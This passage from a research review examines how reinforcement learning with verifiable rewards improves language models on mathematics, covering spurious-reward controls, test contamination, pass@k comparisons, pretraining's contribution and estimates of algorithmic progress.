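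The likely cause is how rejection sampling built its training set. It kept every correct attempt by the base model, which seldom solved the hard problems, so only 595 of the 7,961 examples from the mixed set came from hard problems. GRPO made the same number of attempts at each problem it drew and kept sampling from the model as it improved. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of examples per problem might narrow the gap. Xiong and colleagues, who resampled from the improving model throughout training, found rejection sampling competitive with GRPO.

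Changing the training data can reverse which method does better. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning generalised worse than RL in models that process images as well as text. But it overtook strong RL baselines after the researchers removed the hardest examples from its training data. Chaudhry's filter for problems with mixed results didn't help rejection sampling, though Chaudhry's model learned from its own solutions, whereas the image models learned from correct labels.

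### The missing RL grid

Nobody appears to have run the RL equivalent of Patel and Han's experiment, with data from before and after RLVR. It would start from a single base model and train it on each dataset with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and RLVR. The table shows where partial evidence exists. The studies use different base models and tests, so their scores can't be subtracted from one another.

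| Method | Problems from before RLVR | Problems or environments made for RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Havrilla and colleagues: 41% on GSM8K | Needs added demonstrations |
| Rejection sampling | Zelikman and colleagues: 10.7% on GSM8K; Havrilla and colleagues: 48% | Chaudhry: 66–70% on a counting task |
| RLVR | Havrilla and colleagues: 44% on GSM8K | Chaudhry: 74–79% on the same counting task |

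Including rejection sampling helps separate the benefit of having a verifier from the benefit of learning from wrong attempts. If the rejection sampling is done only once, it also helps separate the verifier's benefit from that of learning from fresh attempts.

Old results can't fill the grid, mainly because they come from such different base models. *DeepSeekMath* reports 88.2% on GSM8K after GRPO on questions related to GSM8K and MATH, about twice what Havrilla and colleagues got with PPO. But the DeepSeekMath model had much better mathematical training before RL, and its reward came from a learned model instead of a simple check. A newer base model's pretraining text may also include solutions to the older problems, which would make the old data look less useful.

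The base model also has to solve some of the problems in every dataset. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that plain GRPO failed on the MATH dataset with Llama-3.1-8B because the problems were too hard. The study used an easier dataset for Llama than for the Qwen models, so its results for the two families differ in data as well as in model. Even when every run works, the ranking of datasets can depend on the base model. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* reports that GRPO on DAPO's problems scored 0.4 points lower than GRPO on DeepMath-103K with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but 4.2 points higher with an 8-billion-parameter one. Repeating the grid with a second base model would show how far its results carry over.

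A dataset's release date is a poor guide to the age of its problems. The same study traced 1.45 million RLVR training items back to 20 original sources and found that few datasets contained anything new. Some of the older problems had changed form, however. Turning multiple-choice competition questions into open ones, which are harder to guess, raised the smaller model's average score after GRPO from 15.0 to 16.4. A good grid would therefore have three datasets: old problems in their original form, the same problems rewritten for automatic checking, and new environments. Comparing the results of training on the first two would show how much adapting existing data to RLVR helps.

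**Supervised fine-tuning on environments.** This combination has no natural score. Using the base model's score treats the environments as worthless without RL, which is reasonable for a laboratory that has no demonstrations and won't buy any. Paying people to record demonstrations would test supervised fine-tuning more fairly, but it would also change the data. Training on a stronger model's successful attempts would be cheaper, but the result would partly reflect that model's RL. The choice could greatly change the measured interaction, so researchers should make it before seeing the results.

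The algorithms have to differ enough for an interaction with the data to show. *GRPO-λ* (2025) compares GRPO with a close variant on several datasets. One dataset gave far worse results with both, apparently because the models often failed to put their answers in a valid format. This is evidence about the dataset, but it tells us little about how data and RL interact. Each algorithm also needs tuning on each dataset. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) tuned ten algorithms on each of 114 datasets in offline RL, where an agent learns from recorded behaviour, and found that tuning could change which algorithm performed best.

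Measuring an interaction takes more runs than comparing two models because it combines the noise in four average scores instead of two. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, as they typically did in Li's experiments, an interaction estimated from n runs per combination has a standard error of 4/√n. Detecting a 3-point interaction with 80% probability would take about 14 runs per combination, twice as many as detecting a 3-point difference between two methods on one dataset. The full grid of three methods and three datasets would need about 126 runs, before any tuning. A laboratory with a smaller budget could begin with 56 runs, testing rejection sampling and RLVR on the old problems and the new environments, since both methods can use both datasets.

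## Separating the effect of RL from what pretraining supplied

Pretraining often gives a base model abilities that it rarely uses. When the model's score rises after RL, part of the gain may come from using those abilities more often rather than from learning new ones. In Wang and colleagues' runs, for example, RL on a single algebra problem also improved performance on geometry.

Researchers who only compare a model before and after RL credit RL with the whole gain, including any part that came from pretraining. To separate the two, researchers have tried rewards that contain no information about the answer, very large numbers of attempts at each problem, different preparation before RL, and pretraining on data they controlled.

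### Placebo rewards

In RLVR, a reward that doesn't depend on whether the answer is right acts as a placebo. It shows how much a model improves without feedback on correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward rule between runs. The table gives the results on MATH500.

| Reward | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
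| No training | 49.4 | |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2 | +13.8 |
| A coin flip for each rollout | 70.8 | +21.4 |
| Answers that match a wrong label | 73.5 | +24.1 |
| Answers that match the untrained model's most common answer | 76.5 | +27.1 |
| Correct answers | 78.5 | +29.1 |

To get wrong labels, the researchers took the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 attempts at each problem and kept only the problems where that answer was wrong, so that run used fewer problems than the others.

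Rewards assigned by coin flip produced 74% as much gain as correct rewards, although they carried no information about which answers were right. On AIME 2024, they raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed the score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, which is little more than one question at most.

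Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. The two OLMo2 models gained substantially only from correct rewards, and random or wrong rewards usually left the Llama models unchanged or made them worse. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which the researchers attribute to similar pretraining data. The 21.4-point gain from random rewards therefore came from an interaction between GRPO and what Qwen2.5-Math had already learned.

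The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using spurious rewards as a standard control and testing on several model families. The recommendation is sensible, and the control is easy to run because random rewards need no verifier.

### A habit that a prompt can change

Much of the Qwen result comes from the model's tendency to write Python. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its MATH500 answers and predicted the output without being able to run it. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they did not. After training with random or wrong rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers.

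If training had only made the model use code every time, without changing how often its answers with or without code were right, its score would have risen to about 61%. That would account for roughly half of the gain from coin-flip rewards. Something else must have contributed, and Shao and colleagues suggest that the model also learned to repeat itself less.

Much of the improvement was possible without further training. The original model scored 64.4% when it was forced to begin each answer with a sentence about using Python. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt improved the model's performance by 19.4%.

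These results make it hard to say what the untrained model's score is, and the relative size of the gains from coin-flip and correct rewards depends heavily on that score. Starting from 49.4%, the gain from coin-flip rewards is 74% as large as the gain from correct rewards. Starting from the 64.4% that the model reached with the Python prompt, it is only 45% as large, at 6.4 points compared with 14.1. The 7.7-point gap between the two gains is more useful because it is the same from either starting point.

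Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on RL for language models and compared the reported starting scores with official or standardised ones. Most of the papers considerably understated how well the model did before RL, and in quite a few cases the RL-trained model scored lower than the correctly measured starting model. Prompts, answer formats, sampling temperature and length limits can all lower the measured starting score. A developer who wants to credit RL with new ability should first find the best score the model can reach before RL with ordinary prompting.

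### Why random rewards have any effect

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement under random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, which takes effect when a token's probability falls below 0.8 times or rises above 1.2 times its old value. Because random rewards give every kind of answer an average advantage of zero, the expected push on the token's probability is zero between those limits. It is upward below the lower limit and downward above the upper one.

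*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequence with two tokens. One has a probability of 0.5 and a range of 0.4 to 0.6, so it can be corrected in both directions. The other has a probability of 0.85, which puts its upper limit at 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so this token can be pushed back up but never down. Over many updates, this asymmetry would favour whatever the model was already likely to write, including Python.

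When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, they didn't see the same improvement within 650 steps, though the results varied a lot between seeds. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

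That calculation is not decisive, because a small push in a constant direction can build up over hundreds of steps, while the ordinary updates under random rewards point in random directions and partly cancel. The training runs are better evidence, and they count against clipping as the main cause.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If 12 of 16 rollouts are correct and the rewards are accurate, subtracting the group mean of 0.75 leaves each correct rollout with 0.25, for a total of 3. By their formula, random rewards remove 3 on average, leaving nothing. If 15 rollouts are correct, the total and the average damage are both 0.94. A strong model loses less because it had less to gain, but the remaining signal averages zero at every level of ability. This can explain why training is smoother for strong models, but not why their scores go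 up, and the cause of that remains unsettled.

### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues argue instead that Qwen had already seen the test questions. They used the same completion test as *Mirage or Method?*, showing models only the first 60% of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of MATH500 questions and gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 2.4% of them correctly. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen models, neither model completed any question exactly.

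They then wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions at random, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Many of the answers are long decimals, which a model almost never gets exactly right, so they replaced the usual all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. For a model's answer a and a true answer b, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

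apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.2 to a problem whose answer is 100 earns about 0.90. An answer of 8,500 where the truth is 8,586 still earns about 0.50.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when trained on 700 of these problems with correct rewards. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer expressions, and rewarding bad answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination caused the MATH500 gains from random rewards.

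The evidence that Qwen had seen many of the MATH500 questions is very good, but the evidence that this caused the gains is weaker, because the long, random arithmetic problems used for comparison differ from MATH500 in more than being new. Random rewards seem to help when a model would probably produce the right answer if not for some minor obstacle. A model can reach that point by memorising the answer or by being good at familiar kinds of problem, so newly written problems in the style of MATH500 would be a better test than random arithmetic.

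Chen and colleagues object that random rewards also helped a Llama model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In a run without clipping, the Llama model's MATH500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. But they report signs of contamination in both the Llama base model and its teacher, so this isn't a clean counterexample. A smaller Qwen model that may also have seen MATH500 gained little, which shows at most that contamination isn't enough to produce the effect.

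*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tries to locate the layers that switch a model from reasoning to recall. The study treats questions that the model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards as leaked. That rule would also include any question the model had learned to solve, so the study can't be used to distinguish leaked questions from learned ones.

### What the placebo can't subtract

Two kinds of training can improve the same answers in different ways, so we can't conclude that 21.4 of the 29.1 points from correct rewards had nothing to do with correctness. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first wrote more Python but later wrote less, as its answers without code improved. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared, but correct rewards still improved the model.

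The two treatments are partial substitutes, like DAPO's two remedies for overlong rollouts. The placebo comparison therefore supports the marginal claim that, for this base model and this test, replacing random rewards with ground-truth rewards adds 7.7 points.

A 300-step run on a 7-billion-parameter model is also poor evidence about much larger RL runs. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Lambert, a co-author of the study, says its results strongly support the view that post-training mainly extracts behaviour that pretraining supplied. He expects this to change as developers spend more on RL. In 2025 he guessed that post-training took 1–3% of the computing used for OpenAI's o1 and 10–30% for its successor, o3.

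### Counting rare successes

Another way to find out what the base model could already do is to let it try each problem many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model is tested on two problems. Before RL, it solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

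| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 16% | 58% | 93% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 50% |

RL nearly tripled the score for a single attempt, but the base model scores higher at ten attempts and much higher at a hundred. Researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n attempts, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the fraction of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. For example, if one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

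In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the pass@k of base models and their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one run that the researchers tracked throughout training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

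"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't add new ones. As evidence, it reports that the base model could solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the RLVR-trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the paper tested this on only two problems.

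Given enough attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every test. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) nevertheless proposes CoT-Pass@K, a measure intended to capture whether the reasoning is correct, and argues that RLVR does improve scores on it.

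Yue and colleagues trained one base model with six RL algorithms and measured how far each trained model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. The gap ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 points, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. They also found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested, so new text from a stronger teacher extended what the model could do. An RL algorithm can't realistically close the whole 43-point gap, however, because pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is correct, while pass@1 allows only one.

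The same consideration limits how well pass@k can separate RL's contribution from pretraining's. A user without a verifier can't tell which of 256 answers is correct, so raising a success rate from 1% to 80% is a large practical gain even if pretraining supplied the ability. There is also no natural limit on the number of attempts, so the claim that a base model could already solve a problem means little unless that number is stated. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a solution.

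### Are the crossings real?

A plot in which two pass@k curves cross is weaker evidence than it looks, because estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts and their errors move together. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, counts a crossover only if the trained model is reliably ahead at some smaller k and reliably behind at some larger one, judged by error bands that hold for all k at once. Yang re-examined nine published models under common length limits, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. Only one met this standard, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for testing nine models.

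The length limit strongly affected the results. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its RL-trained version, DeepScaleR. The grader marks unfinished attempts wrong, so part of the apparent improvement in reasoning comes from learning to finish within the limit. With about 32,000 tokens, the figures fell to 5.6% and 0.4%. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves didn't cross at the shortest limit, crossed without statistical support at 16,000 tokens, and crossed with support at 32,000, which shows that the short limit had hidden the base model's advantage.

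Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training set, with 128 attempts at each problem and the longest limit. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model, but the evidence did not support a loss for the two 7-billion-parameter models.

One of the small models was ProRL, which NVIDIA had trained for unusually long to answer the claim that RL only sharpens existing abilities. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* describes ProRL as showing that more RL steps could extend what a model can solve, though the gains diminished after thousands of steps. In Yang's test, ProRL first fell behind its base model between 12 and 63 attempts. Long training evidently didn't keep it from falling behind on competition mathematics, but may have extended its abilities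 elsewhere.

Yang also found that, on average, RL does not fit the usual description of sharpening, in which it helps on easy problems and hurts on hard ones. When RL helped on problems that the base model solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, it typically made a correct solution two to seven times as likely. The loss came from the 2–3% of problems that the base model could solve but the trained model never solved. On these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common answer. Showing it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution usually did not change the outcome.

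Two AIME 2024 problems show how unpredictable the effect of RL can be. The base model solved each of them in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and sampled up to 4,096 attempts per problem on 3,000 new problems. All four versions did worse than the base model from about 200 attempts onward, while a model trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' result for imitation, but fine-tuning adds worked solutions as well as changing the method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

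*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theory of the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k. In this theory, the model shares strategies across many problems, and RLVR shifts probability toward those that usually work and away from those needed only for a few hard problems. This raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k. The theory fits the small models better than the 7-billion-parameter ones, for which Yang found no measurable drop in pass@k.

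Yang's work gives reason to be cautious about reports of single runs. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports that one RL run on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that RL finds essentially no new solutions. The direction of these changes is plausible, but a 3.4-point drop in one run can't support such a general conclusion.

### Better parts and new wholes

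Considering long problems resolves part of the disagreement. Suppose a base model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 60% of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, and has only about a 4% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but the full solution is new in the sense that the base model was unlikely to produce it in any practical number of attempts.

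*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes an argument of this kind, with theory and experiments, and counts the result as a new ability. Someone looking at the steps could equally call it sharpening. Both terms describe the same change RL made to the model, so we can't decide between them by measuring pass@k further.

However, RL can't start from the 20-step problem. At one success in 27,000, practically every group of rollouts would be all wrong, so GRPO would learn almost nothing. The model first needs shorter problems or a reward for partial progress. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models learned problems they had never solved in their initial attempts, provided that the reward could be made fine-grained enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum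 can also take a model beyond what its base model could do. By contrast, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, RL succeeds only if the base model already gives reasonable probability to the needed answers.

In these cases the new ability depends as much on the choice of problems or the design of the reward as on the update rule. If RL goes beyond the base model only with a well-chosen sequence of tasks, some of the credit seems to belong to the tasks.

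One would most expect this effect in agents that act over many steps. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent for knowledge tasks trained from GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of RL, the better of two attempts by the trained agent scored higher on average than the best of 16 by the original model. The improvement is large, and the researchers read it as evidence of new abilities. But they compared at most 16 attempts, and the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed many more to catch up.

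### The same pretraining with different preparation

Comparing Qwen with Llama changes everything about the base model at once. A better control compares two models that had the same pretraining but differ in their training between pretraining and RL. *Spurious Rewards* contains two such pairs, although the researchers didn't design them for this purpose. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is Qwen2.5-7B with further training on mathematics, and OLMo2-7B-SFT is OLMo2-7B with instruction fine-tuning. The table shows how each model used Python on MATH500 before RL, and what happened when the researchers forced it to begin its answers with Python.

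| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Effect of forcing Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | none | 9.0% | −1.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |

Using Python was helpful for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had further mathematical training, but not for Qwen2.5-7B, and RL pushed the two models in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained mostly on problems where it switched to Python, while 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from problems where it stopped using Python. The same algorithm improved different things depending on the data the model had seen before.

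Instruction tuning taught OLMo2 to write code even though this didn't help it. Rewarding OLMo2-7B-SFT for putting its answer in a box made it worse, but when Shao and colleagues gave that reward only to answers without Python, the model gained 8.9 points. The second reward mainly undid something that the fine-tuning data had taught, but an engineer who tested it only on this model might mistake it for an improvement to RL.

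A third comparison uses Llama models, though it spans two studies with different settings. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards lowered the scores of ordinary Llama models. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised the score of a Llama model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

These pairs show what a given model had learned before RL, but nobody chose their training data to study RL. Experiments that deliberately change mid-training come closer to separating the effect of RL from that of earlier training. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 project, OctoThinker, that trained Llama models on high-quality mathematical text and found large improvements both before and after RL.

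Scores from both before and after RL are needed to tell whether preparation made RL more effective or only gave the model a better starting point. Suppose RL raises a model's score from 10 to 15 without preparation, and from 30 to 50 with it. Preparation raised the final score by 35 points. Of these, 20 were there before RL began. The other 15 are an interaction between preparation and RL, because RL added 20 points to the prepared model and only 5 to the unprepared one.

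### Pretraining on known data

Commercial developers rarely disclose what their models read in pretraining, so researchers can seldom be sure that an ability is new. One solution is to build the whole training pipeline from synthetic tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on problems built from a known set of basic operations. The researchers could control which operations, combinations and settings a model saw at each stage, and check its reasoning step by step.

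In these experiments, RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were at the edge of the model's ability. This would explain many of the conflicting results. If pretraining has covered a type of problem well, the base model will solve it at least once in 128 attempts, and RL can only make success more frequent. If the problems are far too hard, no rollout earns a reward. A team that trains on familiar competition problems and a team that trains on new combinations of known skills can therefore reach opposite conclusions about RL that are each correct for the model they studied.

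In a further test, RL reliably enabled models to apply the same reasoning in a new setting, such as a story about different objects, but only if pretraining had included at least a little material from that setting. A small amount of pretraining data can thus determine whether a much larger amount of RL training is effective. Ablating only the RL stage would never reveal the contribution of that pretraining data.

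For the same total compute, combining mid-training with RL also worked considerably better than RL alone. This result is useful to a laboratory dividing a compute budget, but it doesn't show that one method is better than another, because mid-training brings in additional data. When the verifier rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, the model used shortcuts less.

This is the cleanest evidence available on what pretraining contributes, because the researchers controlled the pretraining data themselves. But the setup is less realistic. Real pretraining text contains many partial examples of any skill, and nobody knows how much of it counts as the "minimal exposure" that transfer needs. The conditions are likely to hold in some form for larger models, but the amount of exposure needed may differ.

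Open models are a compromise between synthetic tasks and models whose training data is undisclosed. OLMo's training text is public, so researchers can search it for test questions, worked solutions or a habit such as writing Python. A search can show that an ability could have come from pretraining, but showing that the material was necessary would require removing it and pretraining again.

### Base models from before public reasoning traces

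Long solutions written by reasoning models spread across the web after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and recent pretraining text contains them. A base model trained on many of them may need only a little RL to start reasoning in the same style. Part of its gain would then come from RL that another company ran, as with the distilled models.

Older models can at least show that RLVR doesn't need such text. Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, both from 2024, improved with correct rewards, and Havrilla and colleagues' even older Llama 2 models also gained from RL. But models that predate R1 may still have trained on machine-written reasoning. In Interconnects, Lambert points to evidence that Qwen2.5-Math may have trained on synthetic solutions made with the help of mathematical tools.

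No published experiment seems to measure how much public reasoning traces in pretraining data add to later RL gains. To test this, researchers could pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on a recent collection of text and the other on the same collection with the reasoning traces replaced by an equal amount of ordinary mathematical writing. Both would then go through the same RL run, with a coin-flip reward as a control and enough attempts per problem to measure pass@k before and after. Comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 one wouldn't isolate the effect of the traces, because the models' size, architecture and other training data also differ.

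## Estimating shares from public records

Outsiders work from benchmark scores, release dates, estimates of training compute, prices, and the time rivals take to catch up, because they can't pretrain a frontier model twice or repeat its RL run with different problems. Each kind of evidence reflects many changes at once, so an analyst needs further assumptions to credit any one change with a share of the gain.

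### Histories of published models

One common method is to fit an equation to models from many different years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected over 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023, using text from Wikipedia and from an older collection called Penn Treebank. They started from a known scaling law for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

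L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that progress makes each parameter and token count for more every year, at a steady exponential rate. The date term in the fitted equation captures any improvement that growth in N and D can't explain. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

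They used Shapley values to divide the gains between pairs of models. The table gives some of the results in percent.

| Pair of models | More parameters | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 12.7 | 46.5 | 4.9 | 35.9 |
| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 48.6 | 32.4 | 2.1 | 16.8 |
| 2016 LSTM to GPT-3 | 64.1 | 25.2 | 1.4 | 9.3 |
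| 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 | 48.7 | 46.3 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

The first two columns add up to the share due to scaling, and the last two add up to the share due to algorithms. Ho and colleagues summarise the split as 60–95% for scaling and 5–40% for algorithms. That range matches the spread between pairs of models rather than a margin of error, since the algorithms' share is 41% in the first row and 5% in the last.

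The split also doesn't show how much of the gain came from data. A bigger dataset counts as scaling, but a better one counts as algorithmic progress, because the equation can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Ho and colleagues list this among their limitations. In the first row, data's share could range from 47%, if all the "better use of data" came from algorithms, to 82%, if it all came from better text.

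Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes coverage from data quantity and quality. Improving coverage means adding data on skills that were missing from the dataset, such as demonstrations of how to build a financial model in a spreadsheet. Such an addition would hardly change loss on Wikipedia articles, however useful it was.

### The 2026 reassessment

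In February 2026 Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, reviewed it and several later estimates in a newsletter for Epoch AI. The error bars on the pretraining estimates ran from about 1.1× to 300× a year. His best guess for all training, including post-training, was about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

Ho thought one of the estimates' main faults was that they leave out most of post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute it takes. This is a serious omission for anyone interested in RLVR. Another was that they don't separate gains from better data from gains from better algorithms. Ho compared GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had grown 10× a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, which is hard to believe of two fairly similar designs.

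Ho thinks much of the gain came from better data, and much of the rest from a few changes that help more at larger scale, like those Gundlach and colleagues measured. He wasn't sure these accounted for the whole gain, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. He also warned that small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the efficiency gain from data to parameters, so the last two columns of the table are especially uncertain.

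The third fault is the assumption that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this can distort the result. If laboratories with weaker algorithms compensate by using more data, large datasets tend to go with poor algorithms, so the fit underestimates how much extra data helps and attributes too much of the improvement to the date.

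Whitfill compared the 2024 study's value for the exponent β in the equation, about 0.04, with the value from controlled experiments, about 0.37. The study's estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, so as a rough first estimate, it is about nine times too high. Correcting for this would lengthen a halving time of eight months to about six years.

That correction is very rough. Whitfill notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. Even the direction of the bias is uncertain, because the laboratories with the most data may also have the best algorithms. In Whitfill's simulations, with true progress set at 45% a year, the method gave an estimate of 93% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

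*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) drops the assumption that laboratories are equal. It divides differences between models into scale, progress shared by all developers, each developer's proprietary technology, and a remainder specific to each model. Scale accounts for most of the performance at the frontier. Shared and proprietary technology matter more for smaller, cheaper models, where the two are about equally important. This addresses the third fault but not the second, because proprietary technology could be a private dataset or a private algorithm.

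Price trends also can't separate the effect of training data from that of algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year because of competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Even if an analyst removed the effects of competition and hardware perfectly, the remainder would still combine gains from data and algorithms.

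### Dividing a reasoning model's gain

Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to measure the effect of reasoning training more directly in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model, and divided that by the compute of the model the reasoning model was probably built on. For o1, with GPT-4o as the presumed base, the result was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Across models and benchmarks, the estimates centred on roughly 10×.

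Part of that gain comes from training and part from writing longer answers. To separate them, Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. They credited training with the difference between the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning. Turning on extended reasoning produced a further gain, which they credited to the longer answers. The two contributions were roughly equal, or about 3.2× each for a tenfold gain.

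This calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. If Anthropic also improved the model in other ways, the training half includes those improvements. Another problem, which Ho and Berg acknowledged, is that the new model wrote two to three times as much as the old one even with extended reasoning turned off.

The philosopher Toby Ord addressed this second problem in October 2025, and *METR Time Horizons* cites his view that recent gains have come mainly from longer reasoning. Ord plotted the newer model's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and got a roughly straight line. He extended the line back to the length of the older model's answers and counted only the gap between the two models' scores at that length as the direct effect of RL. The table gives his results in percentage points.

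| Benchmark | RL at equal length | Longer reasoning | Longer reasoning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord was right to compare answers of equal length. The result matters for costs because a developer pays for RL once but pays for longer reasoning each time someone uses the model, and that reasoning can take up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH.

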